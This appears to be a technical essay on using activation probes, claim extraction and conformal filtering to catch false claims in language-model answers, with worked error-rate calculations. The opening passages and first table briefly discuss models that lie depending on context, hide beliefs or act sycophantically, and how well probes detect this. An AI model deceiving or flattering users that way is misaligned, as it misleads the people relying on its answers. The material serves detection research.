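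Asking a question repeatedly can help distinguish kinds of error that a single score can't. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) separates them by their pattern: a guessing model's answers vary unsystematically, a mistaken model is always wrong, and a deceptive model changes its answer with the context. Orgad and colleagues sorted trivia errors in a similar way, using 30 answers per question. A probe on the activations for one answer could predict whether the model would give many different answers, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. The AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model kept repeating the same wrong answer. This agrees with Cheang and colleagues' finding that guesses leave a clear trace and confident errors don't.

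If a model named a dozen different academies for Vovin, it would probably be guessing. If it named the American Academy under every kind of prompt, it would probably be mistaken, although a model that always told the same lie would give the same answers. If it named the Academia Europaea when asked neutrally and the American Academy only when the prompt gave it a reason to impress someone, lying would be a serious possibility. But the neutral question might have made the right answer easier to recall. Changing the incentive while keeping the rest of the prompt as similar as possible would help to distinguish lying from easier recall.

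Cheang and colleagues recommend combining activations with retrieval but didn't test the combination. None of these experiments measured how many errors of each kind a search would catch, so the last column below is an inference from how document checks work.

| Why the claim is false | What a reading of belief should give | What probes tend to give | Would retrieval catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
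| The model has nothing stored and guesses | About 0.5, or "neither" | Often a low score, as if the model represented the claim as false | Yes if a source covers the point, but sources on obscure subjects often have gaps |
| A strong association produces the wrong answer | High if the model also accepts the finished claim, otherwise low | Scores much like those for correct answers | Usually, since these errors are more common for well-documented subjects |
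| The model has learned a falsehood | A high score | A high score, except for some falsehoods that contradict basic knowledge | Yes, unless the sources repeat the mistake |
| The model has the right answer stored but doesn't recall it | Low if the model recognizes the error | Mixed; the right answer may rank first and still score below 0.5 | Yes, if a source gives the answer |
| The model lies | A low score | Often low for lies told on instruction, unreliable for hidden beliefs and sycophancy | It can catch the falsehood but can't show that the model lied |

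## How errors in extraction and reading combine

Whatever the reason a claim is false, the check catches it only if three things happen. The extractor has to list the claim, the listed claim has to mean what the answer meant, and the probe has to score it below the cut-off. If these steps succeed or fail independently, their rates multiply:

P(caught) = coverage × faithfulness × recall

### An answer with four false claims

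Suppose an answer contains 40 claims, four of them false, and assume for now that the extractor is perfect. The probe has a recall of 72% and a false positive rate of 10%, the figures Obeso and colleagues measured for their best detector on long answers.

On average, the probe catches 4 × 0.72 = 2.9 of the false claims and wrongly flags 36 × 0.10 = 3.6 of the true ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 2.9 / 6.5, or 0.44. The chance that it catches all four false claims is 0.72⁴, or 27%. Deleting every flagged claim would reduce the share of false claims from 10% to about 3%, but nearly three in four answers would still contain an error.

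If all 40 claims are true, the chance that the probe flags none of them is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%. A user who accepted only answers without flags would reject almost every correct answer of this length.

If the extractor captures 95% of the claims and preserves the meaning of 97% of those, the chance of catching a given false claim falls from 72% to 66% (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.72).

| | Perfect extraction | 95% coverage, 97% faithfulness |
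|---|---|---|
| False claims caught, out of four | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| False alarms | 3.6 | 3.4 to 4.1 |
| Precision | 0.44 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
| Chance of catching all four | 27% | 19% |
| Chance of no alarm if all 40 claims are true | 1.5% | 0.8% to 1.8% |

The ranges depend on whether garbling makes the claims false. The probe flags 10% of garbled claims that still look true and 72% of those that become false. Flags on garbled claims don't count as catches here, because the reader would be looking up something that isn't in the answer.

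With these numbers, the probe misses more than the extractor does. A perfect extractor would add about 0.2 catches per answer, while halving the probe's misses would add about 0.5.

### Measured and assumed inputs

The probe's two rates are measurements, but of a slightly different task. Obeso and colleagues scored names, dates and phrases as the model wrote them, and their labels contained errors. Probes on extracted biographical claims have done worse, with an AUROC of about 0.75 in the tests by Han and colleagues. If the scores of true and false claims follow two bell curves of equal width, that AUROC implies a recall of only about 37% at a false positive rate of 10%. The check would then catch 1.5 of the four false claims, even with perfect extraction. (The same assumption gives a recall of 72% for Obeso and colleagues' AUROC of 0.905, so it fits their detector well.)

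The 95% and 97% are assumptions. With Claimify's measured rates of 87.6% for coverage and 99.0% for faithfulness, the expected number of catches is 2.5, and the chance of catching all four is 15%.

The answer's length and error rate are also assumptions. In Bouchard and colleagues' data, answers contained about 25 claims each, and between 21% and 35% of the claims were false, depending on the model and the topic. If 30% of claims were false, the same probe's precision would rise to about 0.76.

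### When claims fail together

Multiplying the rates assumes that failures are independent, but one misread pronoun can garble every claim about a person. Suppose the 40 claims concern four people, ten claims each, and the extractor garbles 3% of claims on average. If it garbles claims independently, 70% of answers contain at least one garbled claim, usually one or two. If it garbles either all ten claims about a person or none, only 11% of answers are affected, but each of those answers has at least ten claims about the wrong person.

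The probe's errors can cluster too. If all four false claims concern the same obscure linguist, whatever makes the probe miss one may make it miss the others. The table compares three probes that each catch 72% of false claims on average. The middle probe catches 94% of false claims about half of the subjects and 50% of false claims about the other half.

| How the probe's misses occur | Catches all four | Catches none |
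|---|---|---|
| Independently | 27% | 0.6% |
| More often for some subjects | 42% | 3% |
| All together or not at all | 72% | 28% |

Clustering makes both complete success and complete failure more likely. The last probe gives no warning for more than a quarter of the answers with four errors.

False alarms cluster in the same way. If a probe wrongly flags 2% of true claims about well-known subjects and 42% of those about obscure ones, and one answer in five is about an obscure subject, the overall false positive rate is still 10%. But the chance that a fully correct answer raises no alarm is 36%, compared with 1.5% if the rate were 10% for every subject. Correct biographies of obscure subjects get about 17 false alarms each.

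Nobody seems to have measured how strongly a truth probe's errors cluster by subject. There is reason to expect some clustering, because models make more mistakes about obscure people and probes can learn to detect guessing instead of falsehood. The errors that a probe is meant to detect also occur together, at least in mathematics. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to map which claims in a solution relied on which others. Half of the maps with any wrong claims linked one wrong claim to another.

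A recall or AUROC pooled over thousands of claims can't show whether a check's mistakes cluster in particular answers. It would help if researchers also reported the share of answers in which the check caught every error and the share in which it caught none.

### From claim scores to a verdict on the answer

Some users want a verdict on the whole answer, which requires combining the claim scores. Suppose 39 claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.05.

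| Rule | Combined score | Effect of the one low score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.93 | Almost none |
| Geometric mean | 0.88 | Small |
| Harmonic mean | 0.66 | Large |
| Minimum | 0.05 | Decides the result |
| Product | 0.007 | Large, but 39 scores of 0.95 already give 0.14 |

If the scores are calibrated and the claims are independent, the product of the scores is the probability that every claim is true. The average score estimates the share of claims that are true.

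Errors partly cancel in an average. In the worked answer with perfect extraction, the probe misses 1.1 false claims and wrongly flags 3.6 true ones, so it flags 16% of the claims when 10% are false. Someone who knows the probe's rates can correct for the difference:

share false = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Here that gives (0.162 − 0.10) / (0.72 − 0.10) = 0.10, which is right. The estimate for a single answer is poor. It comes to four false claims, give or take about three, because the number of flags varies by chance. Averaging over 100 such answers shrinks the margin to about 0.3 claims per answer if their errors are independent. Min and colleagues' automated checker likewise did better on whole sets of biographies than on single facts. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the answers share, such as a tendency to flag claims about obscure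 subjects.

Rejecting an answer when any claim is flagged compounds the probe's errors. The probe in the worked example would reject 98.5% of fully correct 40-claim answers. For 90% of them to pass, it could wrongly flag only about one true claim in 380. Allowing a few flags per answer works somewhat better. If the errors are independent, rejecting answers with seven or more flags would reject 10% of the fully correct answers and 48% of those with four false claims.

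Bouchard and colleagues compared several of these rules. With their simplest good method, a biography's average score correlated at 0.56 to 0.73 with the share of its claims that were correct, depending on the model. Using the minimum score instead lowered correlations by 0.10 to 0.17 on average across the methods they tested. But the comparison favors averaging, because the share of correct claims is itself an average. They add that the minimum may suit high-risk uses, where any unsupported claim matters.

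A weighted average is a compromise. Kartáč and colleagues rate each veterinary claim from 1 to 5 for the harm it could do if it were wrong, and then compute

score = 1 − Σ w^2.426 (1 − v) / Σ w^2.426

where w is the rating and v is 1 if the cited source supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. An unsupported claim with a rating of 5 counts about 50 times as much as one with a rating of 1, so a wrong drug dose can dominate the score while a wrong publication year hardly matters. The exponent is a choice. It makes the claims rated 5 account for half the total weight when all five ratings are equally common.

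They also used this score to measure how much extraction errors matter. They corrected the 11 faulty extractions they had found among 120 segments of text and ran the rest of the system again. The scores of those 11 segments changed by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120 segments.

This is encouraging for extraction from text that already splits well, but the score is an average over about four claims per segment. A fault that changes the verdict on one low-risk claim barely changes the score, but it could reverse a verdict that depended on every claim passing. A probe might also react more strongly to changes in wording than their checker did.

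### When splitting makes the verdict worse

Splitting a text can expose an error that the rest of the text hides. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how, in a three-part claim, good evidence for two parts can outweigh evidence against the third, so that a checker accepts the whole claim. Checking each part separately avoids this, unless the final verdict is a majority vote, in which case the claim would still be accepted because two of its three parts are true.

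Yet several experiments have found that splitting makes the final verdict less accurate. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, explain this with a formula much like the one for catching a false claim. A checker that searches for evidence and judges the whole text has accuracy

A(whole) × (1 − e)

where e is the chance that the search misleads it. If it judges the parts instead, the accuracy is

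A(parts) × (1 − E_split) × (1 − E_search)

The parts are easier to judge, so A(parts) is higher than A(whole), but splitting adds its own errors, and each part needs another search. In an invented example, e is 5% for the whole claim, while the parts have 5% splitting errors and 10% combined search errors. If a weak checker's accuracy is 0.80 on the whole claim and 0.90 on the parts, splitting raises overall accuracy slightly, from 0.76 to 0.77, but for a strong checker with accuracies of 0.88 and 0.92, it lowers overall accuracy from 0.84 to 0.79.

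Hu and colleagues didn't measure these error terms, but their results fit the pattern. On claims from Wikipedia, FActScore's way of splitting raised the balanced accuracy of a weak checker, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%. It lowered that of a stronger one, MiniCheck, from 80.0% to 71.1%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported ones.)

They also built texts of one to nine single-sentence claims and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of parts. For single sentences, the F1 score fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

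Much of the lost accuracy came from errors in splitting answers into claims. On a set of ChatGPT answers, FActScore's splitting lowered GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy from 65.3% on unsplit answers to 57.9%. When Hu and colleagues had a model check the splits for errors and redo them, accuracy rose to 67.0%.

When a claim is accepted only if all its parts pass, the loss from splitting it grows with the number of parts. Zheng and Lee (2025), in *Reasoning-CV*, tested MiniCheck this way on claims that require combining several pieces of evidence. Splitting the claims lowered the F1 score by 4 points with two pieces of evidence, 10 with three and 14 with four.

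Other results are less clear. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the checker, reports that splitting claims made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed effects on specialized checkers, at two to four times the cost. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting claims about numbers into yes-or-no questions lowered performance, mainly because some of the questions drew the model toward side issues.

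These experiments don't show that a truth probe should score whole answers. They measure a single verdict on the whole text, but a check that colors individual claims has to split the text to show which part is doubtful. A probe also doesn't search, so it avoids the error that repeated searches add. When only a single verdict on a short passage is needed, it's still worth testing whether a capable model does better by judging the passage whole.

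### Perfect and predicted labels

The experiments above mix wrong verdicts on the parts with wrong conclusions drawn from the verdicts. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds of error by giving a model the correct verdicts.

They took 399 rumors posted on Twitter during five news events and split them into 1,169 parts. Human annotators labeled each part as true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then judged whether each whole rumor was true or false. The table gives its F1 score, averaged over true and false rumors. Without splitting, the score was 0.564.

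| What the model received | Human labels | Labels predicted by Qwen3 | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part with its own evidence | 0.627 | 0.596 | 0.549 |
| Each part with all the evidence repeated | 0.587 | 0.434 | 0.581 |

Splitting the rumor into parts clearly helped when each part had its own evidence and a correct label. With predicted labels and repeated evidence, splitting did much worse than judging the whole rumor. In that setting, wrong labels also gave worse results than no labels (0.434 compared with 0.581).

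Even with human labels for every part, the score reached only 0.627, so much of the remaining error must arise after the parts are judged. Akhter and colleagues used a language model to combine the parts and didn't compare it with a fixed rule. The labels may also not be enough to determine whether a rumor is false, since annotators marked 8% of the parts as false while 20% of the rumors were false.

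Akhter and colleagues also tried a second source of labels, a graph neural network, which learns from the links between tweets and articles. Its labels for the parts were worse than Qwen3's, with an F1 of 0.46 compared with 0.57. But when each part had its own evidence, the final scores were nearly equal, at 0.584 and 0.596. The network had labeled 35% of the parts "unverified", while Qwen3 had done so for only 16%. They infer that withholding a verdict does less damage later than giving a wrong one.

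The inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The network's final score had a standard deviation of 0.12 between runs, and the network recognized only 4% of the false parts, so it would be useless for finding errors. Still, the result gives some support for assigning a probe's middling scores a third verdict instead of "true" or "false". If a system passed Vovin's 0.48 to the next step as "false", the information about how close the decision had been would be lost.

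### Choosing the cut-off to keep a promise

The 10% false positive rate in the worked answer was arbitrary. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) instead start with a guarantee to the user, such as that 80% of answers will contain no false claims, and work out which claims the system must delete to meet it. Their method, like sAwMIL, uses conformal prediction, which sets limits from labeled examples.

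1. Collect n answers, split them into claims, give every claim a confidence score, and have people label each claim as right or wrong.
2. For each answer, find the score of its highest-scoring wrong claim. The cut-off would have to be above this score to leave the answer free of errors.
3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest. If α is the share of answers that may still contain an error, take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
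4. In each new answer, delete every claim that doesn't score above this value, and have a language model write the remaining claims up as a text.

Suppose the highest-scoring wrong claims in nine labeled answers have scores of 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.38, 0.44, 0.52, 0.61, 0.70 and 0.88. For a promise of 80%, α is 0.2 and the cut-off is the score in position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.70. If a new answer resembles the other nine, its own highest-scoring wrong claim is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. In eight of those places it scores no more than 0.70, so the filter deletes it and every other wrong claim in the answer. The filter would also delete the claim about Vovin, which scored 0.48, but it would delete any true claim that scored 0.70 or less as well.

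In general, if no two of the scores are equal, the guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(no wrong claim remains) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, though a poor score means losing more true claims. Mohri and Hashimoto mostly used the number of times a claim appeared in five other answers to the same prompt, but a truth probe's score would also work.

The guarantee also doesn't require claims in the same answer to fail independently, because the calculation treats each answer as one unit. If ten claims about one person tend to be wrong together, the labeled answers already reflect that. Multiplying rates for single claims would not account for this correlation.

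#### What the guarantee assumes

The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the new answer could just as well have been one of the labeled ones. The guarantee for a cut-off set on biographies therefore doesn't extend to medical answers, or to biographies by a new model.

The 80% guarantee is also an average over all subjects. If two thirds of the questions were about well-known people, a system could meet it by being right on about 95% of those and only 50% of the questions about obscure people. Its answers about someone obscure, like Vovin, would then be much less reliable than the 80% suggests.

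The promised share of error-free answers is also an average over possible sets of labeled answers. In tests with 25 labeled answers per set, the actual share varied from set to set with a standard deviation of about 0.09. If the promised share is 80%, the actual share might therefore be about 71% or 89%. More labeled answers would reduce this variation.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the labels, and it requires that the rewriting step not add or drop claims. Mohri and Hashimoto labeled the answers themselves because they found extensive errors in earlier labels by paid annotators. If the extractor misses a statement, true or false, the new text omits it, because that text contains only listed claims. Incomplete extraction therefore makes the answer less complete but does not let errors through.

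A filter meant to remove claims that the writer model doesn't believe would need labels for belief instead of truth.

#### The cost in deleted claims

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 prompts from each of three datasets. Fewer than a third of GPT-4's original biographies were free of errors, and raising that share to about 80% required deleting roughly half of all claims. On questions people had asked Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points, and on mathematics problems, deleting about a tenth produced the same gain.

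In the worked answer, if the probe's errors are independent, it needs a recall of about 95% on each of the four false claims to have an 80% chance of catching them all, since 0.95⁴ is roughly 0.8. With the two bell curves that fit Obeso and colleagues' detector, this recall comes with a false positive rate of about 40%, so the filter would delete about 14 of the 36 true claims. An 80% chance of catching every false claim in an answer therefore means losing many more true claims than an 80% chance of catching any single one.

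#### Claims that depend on other claims

A filter that deletes claims one at a time can remove a step that the remaining steps depend on. In one of Rubin-Toles and colleagues' examples, a solution calculates the slope of a line in two ways and then sets the two results equal. The filter deletes one of the calculations but keeps the step that uses it.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore require every remaining claim to follow from the claims before it, the question and accepted facts. GPT-4o draws a graph linking each claim to those it relies on. The filter deletes any claim that relies on a deleted one, and sets the cut-off according to whether the remaining claims form a coherent argument. In one version, half of a claim's risk score comes from the claim itself and half from the median risk of the claims derived from it.

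About 90% of the filtered solutions to competition mathematics problems met this stricter standard, and the filter kept close to 80% of the claims. The filtered solutions were also more useful as a starting point. When the model filled in the gaps, its error rate fell from 28% to 10% with the strictest setting, but only to 26% with the simpler filter.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues' proof guarantees a minimum share of sound answers even if the graphs of dependencies between claims are inaccurate. Only the upper limit on that share requires accurate graphs. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) is therefore only partly right to object that the method assumes access to the true dependencies, which may not be available. Inaccurate graphs could still make the filter delete more than it has to, and GPT-4o struggled to draw accurate ones for long solutions.

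The method doesn't work for biographies. On the FActScore prompts, the graphs were nonsensical and contained loops, because one fact about a person's life usually doesn't follow from another. Claims in a biography are related mostly because the model knows some people better than others, so its errors cluster by person.

An extension by Liu and Wu is more relevant to that kind of dependence. Rubin-Toles and colleagues describe it as giving guarantees that hold within particular contexts. A system could then offer a separate guarantee for obscure subjects, if it had enough labeled answers about them. But where the score barely separates true claims from false ones, meeting that guarantee might mean deleting most of the biography.
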